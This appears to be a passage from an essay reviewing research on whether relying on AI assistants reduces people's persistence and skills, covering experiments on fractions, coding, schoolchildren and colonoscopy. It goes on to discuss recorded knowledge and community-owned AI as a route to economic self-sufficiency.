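*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans. Participants worked through problems with or without an AI assistant that could give them the answers on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used AI solved 57 percent of these and the others solved 74 percent. But the researchers had excluded more weak participants from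 the group without AI, which probably exaggerated the gap. They corrected this in a second, larger experiment, where the figures were 71 and 77 percent. In a third, on reading comprehension, they were 76 and 89 percent.

In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group reported using the assistant mainly to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of people who ask for answers.

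Liu and colleagues have better evidence of reduced effort than of lost ability. People do not forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, the participants' pay did not depend on their answers, and in two of the three experiments the AI group skipped significantly more of the final problems. Liu and colleagues also did not test whether the effect lasted beyond the session.

In a randomised trial by Anthropic, 52 mostly junior software engineers completed two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Those with AI help scored 50 percent on a quiz soon afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those who wrote the code themselves. The AI group was only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on finding and explaining errors. Four people who left all the work to the AI averaged 39 percent, while seven who asked it only about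 concepts averaged 65 percent. These groups are tiny and the engineers chose how to use the AI, but the pattern is the same as with fractions.

Longer studies give mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes two randomised trials with opposite results. In one, with 120 participants, students who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In the other, with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, a modest gain that mostly lasted at least a week. The gains were mainly among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it.

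The largest study followed 26,811 Chinese secondary school students for 30 months. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), the study estimated that students' homework scores rose after they adopted AI, while their closed-book exam scores fell and their entrance exam results suffered. The study did not assign AI at random, so students who took it up may have differed from the rest in ways the analysis missed. Still, 30 months of data are more relevant to a zone's prospects than a fifteen-minute session, because the zone would have to recruit its nurses and mechanics from students like these.

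Evidence about experienced workers comes mostly from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for growths that could become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, but in only 22.4 percent of those they examined without AI in the three months afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that the doctors' skill had declined. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection. A decline in skill should also have reduced the number of growths found per examination and the number of advanced growths found, but neither fell significantly.

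*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before they used AI and in 27.2 percent after they stopped. Less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but afterwards they performed about as well as they had before it, after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors had gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. A moderate decline is also within the margin of error.

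If experienced workers keep their skills but trainees never acquire them, an economy loses those skills when the last experienced workers retire. The student results support this danger more strongly than the colonoscopy results support the danger of sudden forgetting. The loss would take decades, though, and schools and employers could respond in the meantime. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) argues that skill loss depends on how people use AI, and that a better-designed assistant can help them keep practising. It notes that assistants which withhold answers have prevented losses in earlier studies but have not yet left people better off than those without AI.

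### Recorded knowledge and AI that people own

The main reply is that people can now record knowledge and copy it almost for free. When a hunter died in an epidemic, a lifetime of skill was lost. A zone could keep textbooks, repair manuals and filmed demonstrations on a few hard drives, so its members could look up how to build a water pump instead of having to remember.

Written knowledge still leaves gaps, as American weapons engineers discovered in the 2000s. They needed more of a classified material, code-named Fogbank, that the government had last made in 1989. Most of the people who had made it were gone, and the records were thin. The engineers reconstructed the process, but their product did not work properly. They eventually found that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential. The earlier workers had not known this, so they had never written it down. Recovering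 this one process took years and tens of millions of dollars, and a small zone would have to recover many at once.

AI could make self-sufficiency easier. A village with a capable model could diagnose illnesses, design spare parts and plan its planting without a specialist in each field. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft, and 36.9 percent described using AI to do work that had previously been beyond them. This evidence is self-reported and comes from a company that sells AI. It supports the idea that AI can replace missing specialists, but the developers had access to AI at the time, so it does not show that people would cope if they lost it.

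A group that used AI this way would no longer have a zone without AGI, though it could still be independent of the big owners. In the three-period example, suppose the group's own AI doubled what the group could make by itself in the last period, from 40 to 80. The group would still be poorer than it was before contact, but it could turn down the offer of 50, and outsiders would have to offer more than 80 for it to gain from trade.

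The group would have to control the AI for this to work. A group can keep running a model it has downloaded only as long as its computers last. A group that only subscribes to a model can lose access much faster, as foreign users of Fable 5 did within hours in June 2026.
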